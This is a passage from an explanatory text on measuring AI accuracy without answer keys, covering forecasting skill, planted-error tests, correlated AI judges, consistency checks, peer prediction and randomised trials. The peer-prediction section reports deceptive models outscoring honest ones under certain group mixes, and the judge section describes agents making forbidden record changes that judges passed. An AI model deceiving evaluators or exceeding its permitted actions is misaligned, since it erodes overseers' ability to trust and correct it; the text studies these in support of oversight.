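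A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because rare events are easy to forecast: "almost certainly not" will nearly always be right. Evaluators therefore compare the system with a forecaster who gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, every time. This is a comparator that involves no people. If the base rate is 0.2, its score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², which is 0.16. The skill score is then

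Skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference score)

A system that scores 0.12 has a skill of 1 − 0.12/0.16, or 0.25. It has removed a quarter of the reference's error.

Suppose the city's system estimates the chance that each of 1,000 writers will need an ambulance within a month. It gives 200 writers a 60% chance, and 120 of them need one. It gives the other 800 a 10% chance, and 80 of them need one, for a total of 200.

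| Forecaster | Correct if rounded to yes or no | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 80% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Always 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| The city's system | 84% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Perfect foresight | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The first three are almost equally accurate but differ in skill. The base rate used to calculate skill has to come from the same set of cases as the forecasts. Only one in 500 of all the city's messages is an urgent plea, so always forecasting that rate gives a reference Brier score of about 0.002. A vendor who advertised a score of 0.002 on those messages would have shown no skill.

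Acting on a forecast can change the outcome used to test it. If staff visit everyone given a 60% chance of an emergency and their help prevents emergencies, good forecasts will look like false alarms. The city could avoid this by running the system on old messages that staff never read and checking what happened to the people who wrote them.

### Forecasting scientific advances

Old cases carry a different risk when the events are public, because a model may have read about them in training. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, therefore scored six models mainly on events that happened after each model's training data ended. They generated 17,429 questions from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines, dating from January 2024 to March 2026. Depending on the question, a model had to predict whether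 an advance would happen by a certain date, choose which of four approaches would achieve it, describe a method in detail, or predict the month in which the result would appear.

The models were good at picking the approach. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The six models were between 45.3% and 52.6% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen at all, which is about the same as tossing a coin and worse than always answering "No", which would have been right 57% of the time. They also dated the advances too late, by an average of 5 months for LLaMA 3.3 and 36 months for GPT-4o. Letting models search for information from before their cutoff improved the forecasts in a test on 500 of the events, but did not fix them.

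The poor yes-or-no results are weaker evidence than they look. Many of the questions whose answer is "No" are altered versions of a real finding. They are marked "No" because the paper found something else, but another laboratory might have found what the altered version describes. The four models that could be tested on events from both before and after their cutoff were at most 1.2 percentage points better on the earlier events, which they could have read about. This suggests the questions were hard for reasons other than having to predict the future. The 57% may also be too strict a comparison, because the reported accuracies combine each question with a reversed version, and always answering "No" gets exactly one question in each pair right.

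The dates have a selection problem because every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. If a model expected something in 2025 that still hasn't happened, the set has no question on which to mark that forecast as too early, so forecasts will tend to look late. A forecaster who answered "February 2025" every time would never be more than 13 months off, whereas LLaMA 3.3, the best of the six on dates, was more than a year off on a quarter of its questions. Only someone who knew the period in advance could have chosen that date, but the example shows how much the choice of cases can affect a score.

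All six models are now behind the frontier, so the study's design will probably outlast its results.

### Late outcomes and missing attempts

Outcomes can take so long to arrive that the system has changed in the meantime. Anthropic uses its models to find security flaws in open-source software and reports them to the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. A patch is good evidence that a flaw was real, but a missing patch is only weak evidence against it, because the maintainers may not have got to it yet.

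An evaluator also needs to know the total number of attempts, including the failures. Suppose a company publishes 50 correct predictions of events with a base rate of 0.2. That is impressive if it made 60 predictions, but if it made 250, it could have got 50 right by picking events at random.

Anthropic uses Claude to search for vulnerabilities. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reports that, as of May, there were 23,019 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726. Precision among the reviewed cases was therefore 90.8%. Across all candidates, it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 21,119 is real, to 99.2%, if they all are. The true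 figure may well be near 90%, but Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the reviewed cases are not a random sample.

Failed attempts matter less for proofs, because a proof that a model finds on its thousandth try is as valid as one it finds on its first. They still matter for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem. In the software project, Anthropic is publishing the formal statements for programs it could not prove safe as well as for those it could, which helps readers judge how likely that is.

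### Planted errors and the AAAI-26 pilot

Planted cases let an evaluator test a system without waiting for later outcomes. The evaluator takes material that seems sound, inserts a known error into each item and runs the system on it. The share of these errors that the system finds is its recall on planted errors.

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) used this method alongside a trial at AAAI, a major AI conference. AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, and all 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones. The system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It did not give scores or replace any reviewers. Reviewing all the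 papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought that the AI reviews contained more technical errors and gave more undue weight to minor issues. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

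These are opinions of people who chose to respond and knew which review came from a machine. Only 2,009 of the responses concerned AI reviews. More importantly, someone can only notice that a review missed an error if they know about the error.

To test an AI reviewing system, Biswas and colleagues took papers accepted the year before and had a language model insert one flaw into the source text of each of 783 test copies. Another model checked whether each review identified the flaw. The full system found 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness, finding 76%, and worst on flaws in the account of a paper's significance, finding 45%. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of those, so some were lost when the system compiled the final review, a problem that a survey would have been unlikely to reveal.

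The test measures only recall. A reviewer that flagged everything would find most of the planted errors without being penalised for false alarms. The evaluator also cannot treat every other complaint as false, because published papers contain real errors too.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. If a model changes a number in one table, the new number may contradict the abstract, while an author's own mistake often runs consistently through the whole paper. Natural errors in a published paper are also ones its authors and reviewers missed. When language models both insert the errors and judge the reviews, the test may favour the sort of error that language models notice.

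Instead of planting errors, evaluators can use real ones that people discovered later, as Anthropic did when it tested ways of finding logic bugs on historical cases. These are more natural, but they include only errors that somebody eventually found, and the model's training data may include them.

The difference between planted and real pleas could decide whether the city keeps its system. Suppose staff write 200 urgent pleas, mix them in with the real messages, and intercept them before anyone sends help. The system finds 196, or 98%. At that rate it would miss 40 of the year's 2,000 real pleas, which is within the council's limit of 50. But staff who invent a plea tend to make the need obvious. Suppose half of the real pleas are indirect, such as a complaint about a broken boiler that mentions a newborn baby in passing, and that the system finds 98% of the obvious pleas but only 82% of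 the indirect ones. Its recall on real pleas is then 90%, and it misses 200 a year, which is well over the limit.

The city could make the test more realistic by rewriting the 20 real pleas that staff found in the last year of the old arrangement, with new names and details. Some of these would be oblique, but only in ways that human readers had recognised. A random audit of the messages the system passed over would not depend on anyone's idea of what a plea looks like, but staff would have to read many messages to find a few missed pleas.

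## Estimating errors when nobody knows the right answers

Evaluators can't check most AI outputs against a proof or later outcome, and planted cases may be easier than real ones. They can still compare outputs with one another, which costs almost nothing, or pay experts to judge a small sample. Comparisons expose some errors, but evaluators need the experts' judgments to estimate how many remain.

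### When two systems agree

Suppose two classifiers answer yes or no to the same questions. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with the same accuracy p, make errors independently, and agree on 82% of the questions, then p is either 0.9 or 0.1. Two classifiers that are right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Two that are right 10% of the time also agree on 82%, but they are both right on 1% and both wrong on 81%. A handful of questions with known answers is usually enough to rule out the second case, and the agreement rate then gives the accuracy of both.

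This stops working when the classifiers make the same mistakes. If each has an error rate of e, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes

P(agree) = 1 − 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

An agreement rate of 82% then fits very different levels of accuracy:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each classifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.39 | 82% |
| 0.57 | 70% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

The evaluator sees only the 82%, which doesn't reveal the correlation.

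Language models' errors can be highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the errors had been independent.

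Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. Choosing models from different developers also helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activations. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against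 0.36), but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

### The Dawid–Skene method

With three classifiers, an evaluator can estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. Suppose each is as accurate on yes cases as on no cases, and their errors are independent. For a classifier with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The first two classifiers then agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2, and the same formula holds for the other pairs.

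If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then the products are a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and classifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for classifier 2 and 70% for classifier 3.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, the method estimates the share of cases in each class and a confusion matrix for each judge, which records how often the judge gives each answer when the truth is yes and when it is no. A common way to run it is:

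1. Guess the label of every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a yes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 gives better judges more weight. Suppose that the right answer is yes in half of all cases, and that classifier 1 votes no on a case while the two weaker classifiers vote yes. The odds of a yes are 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.056 to 0.054, which is a probability of 51%. The one good classifier almost cancels out the two weaker ones.

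The method assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose classifiers 2 and 3 are versions of the same model. Each is right 70% of the time, and they agree on 95% of cases. Classifier 1 is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently, so it agrees with each of the others on 66% of cases. The method then estimates accuracy at 67% for classifier 1 and 97% for the other two. The best classifier is ranked last because the other two agree with each other so often.

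*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models because the models share training data, benchmarks and training methods. Without that assumption, the votes give only bounds on the error rates. In Kohli's experiment, neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent voters.

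### A consensus that was right, and why that proves little

How often a model agrees with the consensus is sometimes an excellent guide to its accuracy. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four AI models eye charts on which a letter E points left, right, up or down. They ran each model in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode, then compared the accuracy of each of the eight combinations with how often it matched the most common answer across all eight. The two measures had a correlation of 0.998. For instance, GPT in fast mode matched the consensus on 97.2% of letters and was right on 97.0%, while Gemini in fast mode matched it on 44.2% and was right on 43.0%.

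Each model's answers also counted towards the consensus, which makes the match look slightly better than it should. A more important reason for the result is that the models tended to make different errors. Gemini's errors mostly pointed to the right and Claude's mostly pointed down, so they did not combine into a wrong majority. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree with each other.

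Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, proved that when AI agents judge items by the same features, agreement alone can't show whether their consensus is right, however many agents take part. For example, two cities could receive identical messages, but people who write politely about a broken boiler might usually be in danger in one city and only annoyed in the other. Agents that see only the wording would give the same outputs in both cities, so their agreement rates would be the same, but their accuracy could be high in one and low in the other.

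Adding agents wouldn't reduce the errors below a certain level. If 30% of messages with a particular wording are urgent, any system that sees only the wording will be wrong about at least 30% of them. Chang and Zhang draw a similar conclusion about Dawid–Skene. The method estimates error rates against a hidden label that explains the pattern of votes, but the votes can't show whether that label is correct.

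The eye-chart result is consistent with this. Wasif and colleagues knew which way every E pointed, so they could check that the consensus was usually right. They warn that if the models shared a bias, the consensus would have it too. Someone with a new task and no answer key can't know whether the consensus is usually right on that task.

### Consistency tests

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answers may still know how they should relate to one another. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr built a general test on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The evaluator chooses a rule that the right answers must satisfy, whatever they are, and runs the system on a set of inputs to which the rule applies. If the outputs break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

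Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person, rates equivalent positions consistently. The program rates positions from −1, a loss, to 1, a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns can't change who is winning, so the ratings should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, they differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Even a beginner can see that two different ratings of equivalent positions can't both be right, although no person could have judged whether each rating was correct.

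The method also suits forecasts, because it gives a result before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. They measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In a simple version, a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning. A trader can sell the forecaster a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

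On questions whose outcomes the researchers knew, violations of some rules correlated above 0.9 with the forecasters' Brier scores, while violations of others were poor indicators of accuracy. When the researchers adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the new forecasts still broke other rules and were no more accurate. Consistency is therefore a weaker sign of quality in a system tuned to be consistent.

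For factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those 10, they also accept the true claim, so an evaluator can see that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. In the other 4, they accept only the false claim, and the evaluator can't distinguish this from a correct answer. The test therefore shows that the models share errors on at least 6% of pairs, but it sets no useful upper limit. On three of the datasets they tried, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the test could certify only 2% to 11%.

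Consistency tests can find weaknesses that an accuracy score misses. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across logical rewordings for only 60.3% of them. But passing such a test is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a system that ignored every message in Polish would pass any test that reworded those messages in Polish. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found that models gave 60% of their wrong answers to financial questions with high consistency.

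### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from research on crowdsourcing, in which someone pays strangers for answers that are hard to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It needs at least two participants, which are the models under evaluation, and an "expert", which can be a much weaker model. For each question, the evaluator takes these steps:

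1. Collect an answer from every participant.
2. Choose one participant as the target, and have the expert calculate how probable the target's answer was.
3. Show the expert the answer of another participant, the source, and have it calculate that probability again.
4. Give the source the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The evaluator repeats this with the roles changed and averages each participant's scores as a source. A source scores log 2, or 0.69, if its answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability to 0.1. An honest and informative answer should help to predict what others wrote, unlike a misleading or empty one. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. This is still approximately true when their beliefs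 differ, if there are enough participants and experts.

Peer prediction works best when the expert is far weaker than the participants. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, AI models that simply judged the answers did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source does more damage and is easier to detect. When the expert was about as large as the largest participant, peer prediction scores had a correlation of −0.16 with whether answers were correct, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size.

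Results also vary by subject. The correlation between a model's peer prediction score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Ranking models by this score in general knowledge would therefore tend to favour the worse ones. In one test with four participants, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half of the group, although the method worked better with a smaller expert. Popular misconceptions are also a problem, because repeating one helps to predict what everyone else will say.

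### How AI judges err

Evaluators without an answer key usually use an AI judge, a language model that passes or fails another system's output. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested AI judges on 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents deal with airline and shop customers and can change customers' records. Two people labelled 120 conversations, and Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160.

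The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. But when judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, it wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. According to the human labels, agents handled the request correctly in about 57% of conversations, but a company that relied on this judge would have reported about 95%.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed all 11, but a simple program caught them all by checking whether the task called for a change to the records and whether one had occurred. A company could use the same check only if someone first specified which requests should lead to a change.

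A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. These errors nearly cancel, so its overall pass rate would have been about right even though about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. With the company's policy document in its prompt, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers had judged fully correct. The two labellers were Im and a colleague, so an independent repeat would be useful, but their involvement is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 57% and 95%.

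The example verdicts in a judge's prompt can change the pass rate. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that the judge became more lenient when most of the examples were acceptances, but did not become stricter when most were rejections. Evaluators therefore need to measure a judge's errors with the same prompt and the same kind of cases as in the real evaluation.

### Cases that every system missed

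A judge that reads only flagged cases can help to estimate precision but not recall. Chang and Zhang show how little the flagged cases reveal about the rest. Let a be the share of all items that the agents pass on, p their precision, and H the share of all items that are relevant but that no agent passed on. Then

recall = ap / (ap + H)

Nobody has checked the items that H counts, so H could be anything from 0 to 1 − a. Recall is therefore between ap / (ap + 1 − a) and 100%.

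Chang and Zhang illustrate this with a conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of those. Anywhere from none to all of the other 800 papers could also be acceptable, so the AI reviewers' recall is between 13% (120/920) and 100%.

The overlap between the reviewers narrows the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair alone nominated 6, and all three nominated 12. If we leave out everything reviewer 3 nominated, reviewer 2 found 36 acceptable papers, and reviewer 1 also found 6 of these, or one in six. Suppose that reviewer 1 also found one in six of the acceptable papers that reviewer 2 missed. Reviewer 1 found 30 of those, so there must have been 180, and both reviewers missed 150. As a formula,

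missed = (found only by 1 × found only by 2) / found by both = 30 × 30 / 6 = 150

Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark some animals, release them and count how many of those turn up in a second catch.

AI reviewers tend to find the same easy papers, so the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. In that case, the estimate of 150 missed papers is a minimum, and recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. If the reviewers are specialists, the formula can instead exaggerate how many papers they missed, because a reviewer who knows only biology and one who knows only physics will rarely nominate the same paper. Overlap also cannot rule out a large group of papers that no reviewer would nominate.

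The conference could spend its remaining money on another AI reviewer or on checking rejected papers. If a fourth reviewer is interchangeable with the first three, it will add at most 90/3, or 30, acceptable papers on average, since 90 papers had only one nomination. Alternatively, experts could read a random 192 of the 800 papers that no reviewer nominated. They could then estimate the number of acceptable papers missed to within 50, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the reviewers. The number of papers to read wouldn't grow even if the conference used a hundred AI reviewers.

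### Auditing the city's unflagged messages

The city that receives a million messages a year can check its system in the same way. Suppose the system once looked only for pleas from people in serious danger, but is now meant to flag every message that needs action within days, including reports of burst pipes and faulty traffic lights. It flags 20,000 messages, and staff confirm that 12,000 are urgent, so its precision is 60%. The other 980,000 go unread, so recall could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all of them are urgent, to 100%, if none are.

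The city then draws an audit sample of 2,000 random messages from the 980,000. Experts read them all and find 4 urgent ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, and 0.2% of 980,000 is 1,960 missed messages. Estimated recall is 12,000 out of 13,960, or 86%.

Four urgent messages are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of urgent messages runs from 0.055% to 0.51%, or between about 530 and 5,010 missed messages. Recall is therefore between roughly 71% and 96%. That range is still far narrower than 1.2% to 100%, and the reading takes only about 33 hours at a minute per message.

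Reading 20,000 messages instead would take about 330 hours. If 40 of them were urgent, the estimate would still be 86%, but the range would shrink to between 82% and 90%. Even if the original 2,000 contained no urgent messages, the system could still have missed nearly 1,500 among the 980,000, at 95% confidence.

The experts' mistakes matter more than usual because urgent messages are rare outside the flagged set. If experts mistake one ordinary message in a thousand for an urgent one, they will raise about two false alarms in 2,000 messages. Two of the four finds would then be wrong, the estimate would fall to 980 missed messages, and recall would rise to 92%. A second expert can check the four finds in minutes, but checking whether the first experts overlooked any urgent messages takes much longer because somebody has to reread all the others.

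### Correcting an AI judge with a small expert sample

Expert labels can also make a biased AI judge useful. An evaluator has the judge rate a large number of cases and has experts rate a small random sample, which the judge rates too. The sample shows how far the judge is off on average, and the evaluator subtracts that from the judge's overall result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

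estimate = judge's average − average of (judge's rating − expert's rating) in the sample

Suppose a company has 10,000 customer conversations and a judge like Im's GPT-4.1-mini, which passes 95% of them. Experts label a random 400, and the judge's pass rate on those is 38 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is 95 − 38, or 57%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the experts are right.

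But it may be no more precise than the experts' labels alone. The margin of error depends on how much the judge's mistakes vary from case to case. The table gives the 95% margins for this example, using the error rates Im measured for two judges and those of a hypothetical better one.

| Method | False passes | False fails | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 expert labels, no judge | n/a | n/a | ±4.9 points |
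| With GPT-4.1-mini | 39.9% | 1.8% | ±5.1 points |
| With GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 13.2% | ±5.1 points |
| With the better judge | 2.5% | 2.5% | ±2.4 points |

The company would do slightly better by averaging the experts' labels and ignoring the judge if it had either of Im's judges. With the better judge, 400 labels are as useful as about 1,640 without a judge. A judge can save that many labels only if it is more capable than the system it evaluates. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that otherwise no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

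The correction can matter even more when an evaluator compares two versions of a system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes an invented case in which a student adds a plain-writing mode to an AI tool. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the scores show no improvement. After the student corrects them with human labels, they show a clear benefit. Using the same correction for both versions would have missed this benefit, because the judge's bias was different for each.

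Other methods make stronger assumptions to get more from scarce labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes limits on the judge's error rates, which makes estimates more stable but slightly biased. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated estimation, as Dawid–Skene does, but holds expert labels fixed and uses each classifier's confidence as well as its verdict. With 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its estimates of accuracy and similar measures had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone.

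Experts need to label only the cases on which two systems disagree to find out which is more accurate, because on every other case both are right or both are wrong. But Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) show in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* that these labels may not be enough to tell which system has the better F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. In their example, two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. The first says yes to all three and is right about one, so the second is more accurate. Four of the ten items are true yeses, so three of these are among the items on which the classifiers agree. If both found those three, the second has the higher F1 score, at 0.86 against 0.80. If both missed them and wrongly said yes to three others, the first is ahead, at 0.20 against 0. A city choosing between two systems for finding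 urgent messages by their F1 scores would therefore need experts to read some of the messages that neither system flagged.

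## Randomised trials and the loss of people who work without AI

Expert labels can show how many urgent messages a system finds, but not whether finding them changes what happens to the people who wrote them. Measuring that effect requires comparing their outcomes with those of similar people without the system. The most reliable way to do this is to withhold the system from some people, places or weeks at random.

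In a randomised trial, the people without the AI system carry on as they otherwise would, and the evaluator records how they fare. Nobody has to do the system's job by hand, so a trial is possible even for work that no person ever did. But some people must still be able to go without the AI, and for some kinds of work that is getting hard to arrange.

### A coin toss for every writer

In the city that gets a million messages a year, 70% of the 2,000 people in danger who wrote in got help in time with the AI system running, but nobody knew how many would have got it in time without the system.

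Suppose the city now tosses a coin for each writer. The system reads the messages from one half. The other half, the holdout group, keep the old arrangement, in which staff read a random 1% of messages. The city assigns writers rather than messages because someone in trouble may write several times. After a year, 70% of the writers in danger in the system's group have got help in time, compared with 40% in the holdout group. Because the city assigned writers by chance, the two groups should be alike on average in age, illness, helpful neighbours and everything else. The 40% therefore estimates what would have happened to everyone in danger without the system. The effect is about 30 percentage points, or 600 more writers helped in time each year once the system reads every message.

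The city has to measure the outcome in the same way in both groups, which is harder than randomising. The system flags most of the pleas in its own group, but nobody reads most of the holdout's messages. The city could hire people to read a random 100,000 messages from each group afterwards and find out what happened to the roughly 200 writers in danger in each. That would take two people a year and give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

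The city could also skip the reading and compare something that hospitals record for everybody, such as emergency admissions within a month. But only one message in 500 is an urgent plea, so ordinary admissions would far outnumber those the system prevents. If 1% of writers go to hospital anyway and the system prevents 300 admissions in its half, the city would count about 4,700 admissions in that half and 5,000 in the other. The difference of 300 exceeds the margin of error of about 190, so the city could detect the effect, but it couldn't with a holdout of only 10% of writers.

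A large holdout leaves many pleas unread, which is hard to defend if the system works. The city can reply that it left 99% of messages unread for years, and that it doesn't yet know whether the system's benefits outweigh the harm from 4,200 false alarms a year. That reply gets weaker as results come in, so the city should decide beforehand how clear the benefit must be to end the trial.

### Interference

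The coin toss gives the right answer only if each writer's outcome doesn't depend on which group other writers are in. In the city, both groups rely on the same staff. If staff are busy with the system's false alarms, people in the holdout group who phone for help may wait longer. Suppose this cuts the share of the holdout group who get help in time from 40% to 35%. The measured effect will then be 35 points when the true effect is 30. Interference between the groups can also hide a benefit. If staff who visit one flat notice that the neighbour is in trouble too, the holdout group's share might rise to 45%, and the measured effect will be 25 points.

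Even results from the system's own group can be misleading, because staff may respond faster during the trial than they could if the system read every message. It sends them 3,000 alerts a year when it reads half the messages, and would send 6,000 if it read them all.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way the interference spreads, and gives teams and school classes as examples of groups whose members affect one another. If each of the city's 20 districts has its own staff, the city can assign whole districts at random, and false alarms in one will no longer delay help in another.

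This reduces precision, because writers in the same district share a hospital, a housing stock and a team of social workers. If 2% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between districts, 100 pleas from one district carry as much information as about 34 independent ones. (The same formula converts correlated AI judges into effective votes.) Even if the city traced all 2,000 writers, its margin of error would grow from about 4 points to about 8.

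The city could instead toss a coin each week to decide whether all staff work with the system or without it. But a backlog from a week with the system can delay replies the week after, and staff may remember what they learned to look for while using it. Leaving the first few days after each switch out of the count deals with the backlog, but not with the learning.

A staggered rollout is easier to defend in public because everybody gets the system in the end. Suppose ten districts, chosen by lot, start in January and the rest in July. By June the share of writers who get help in time has risen from 40% to 70% in the early districts. In the others it has risen from 40% to 45% because of a mild winter. The effect is 25 percentage points, but a before-and-after comparison in the early districts would have given 30. From July there are no districts without the system to compare with, so the rollout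 can't show whether the effect lasts.

Companies often release products in stages anyway. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance, and one called staged releases an underused source of evidence. Staged releases are most useful when the order is random. If the best-organised district volunteers to go first, its results may be due more to its organisation than to the system.

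### Therabot and the waiting list

A trial measures an effect relative to what the comparison group gets. Suppose that 40% of writers in danger get help in time under the city's old arrangement, 55% with a cheap keyword filter and 72% with ten hired readers. If 70% get help in time with an AI system, its effect is +30, +15 or −2 percentage points, depending on the comparison. All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what the city would otherwise do with the money.

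A 2025 trial compared Therabot, an AI therapy chatbot, with a waiting list. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth, where the chatbot was developed, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and told the other 104 they would get it after eight weeks.

Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The chatbot's effect is the difference, 3.5 points. About two fifths of the users' improvement would probably have happened without it, perhaps because people join such trials when they feel worst. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth's announcement reported an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but that is a before-and-after figure, so it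 includes improvement that would probably have happened without the chatbot.

The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, which is the relevant comparison for somebody who can't get a therapist. It doesn't show that Therabot is better than a therapist, an ordinary chatbot or a daily text message asking how someone feels. Participants rated their bond with it about as highly as patients elsewhere rate their bond with human therapists, but the trial assigned nobody to a therapist. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Staff also watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the treatment was a chatbot with human supervision.

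People who expect treatment in eight weeks have a reason to put off looking for help, so waiting may be worse than getting no treatment. In 2014 Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment. If that happened here, part of the 3.5 points is harm from waiting.

### METR's first developer study

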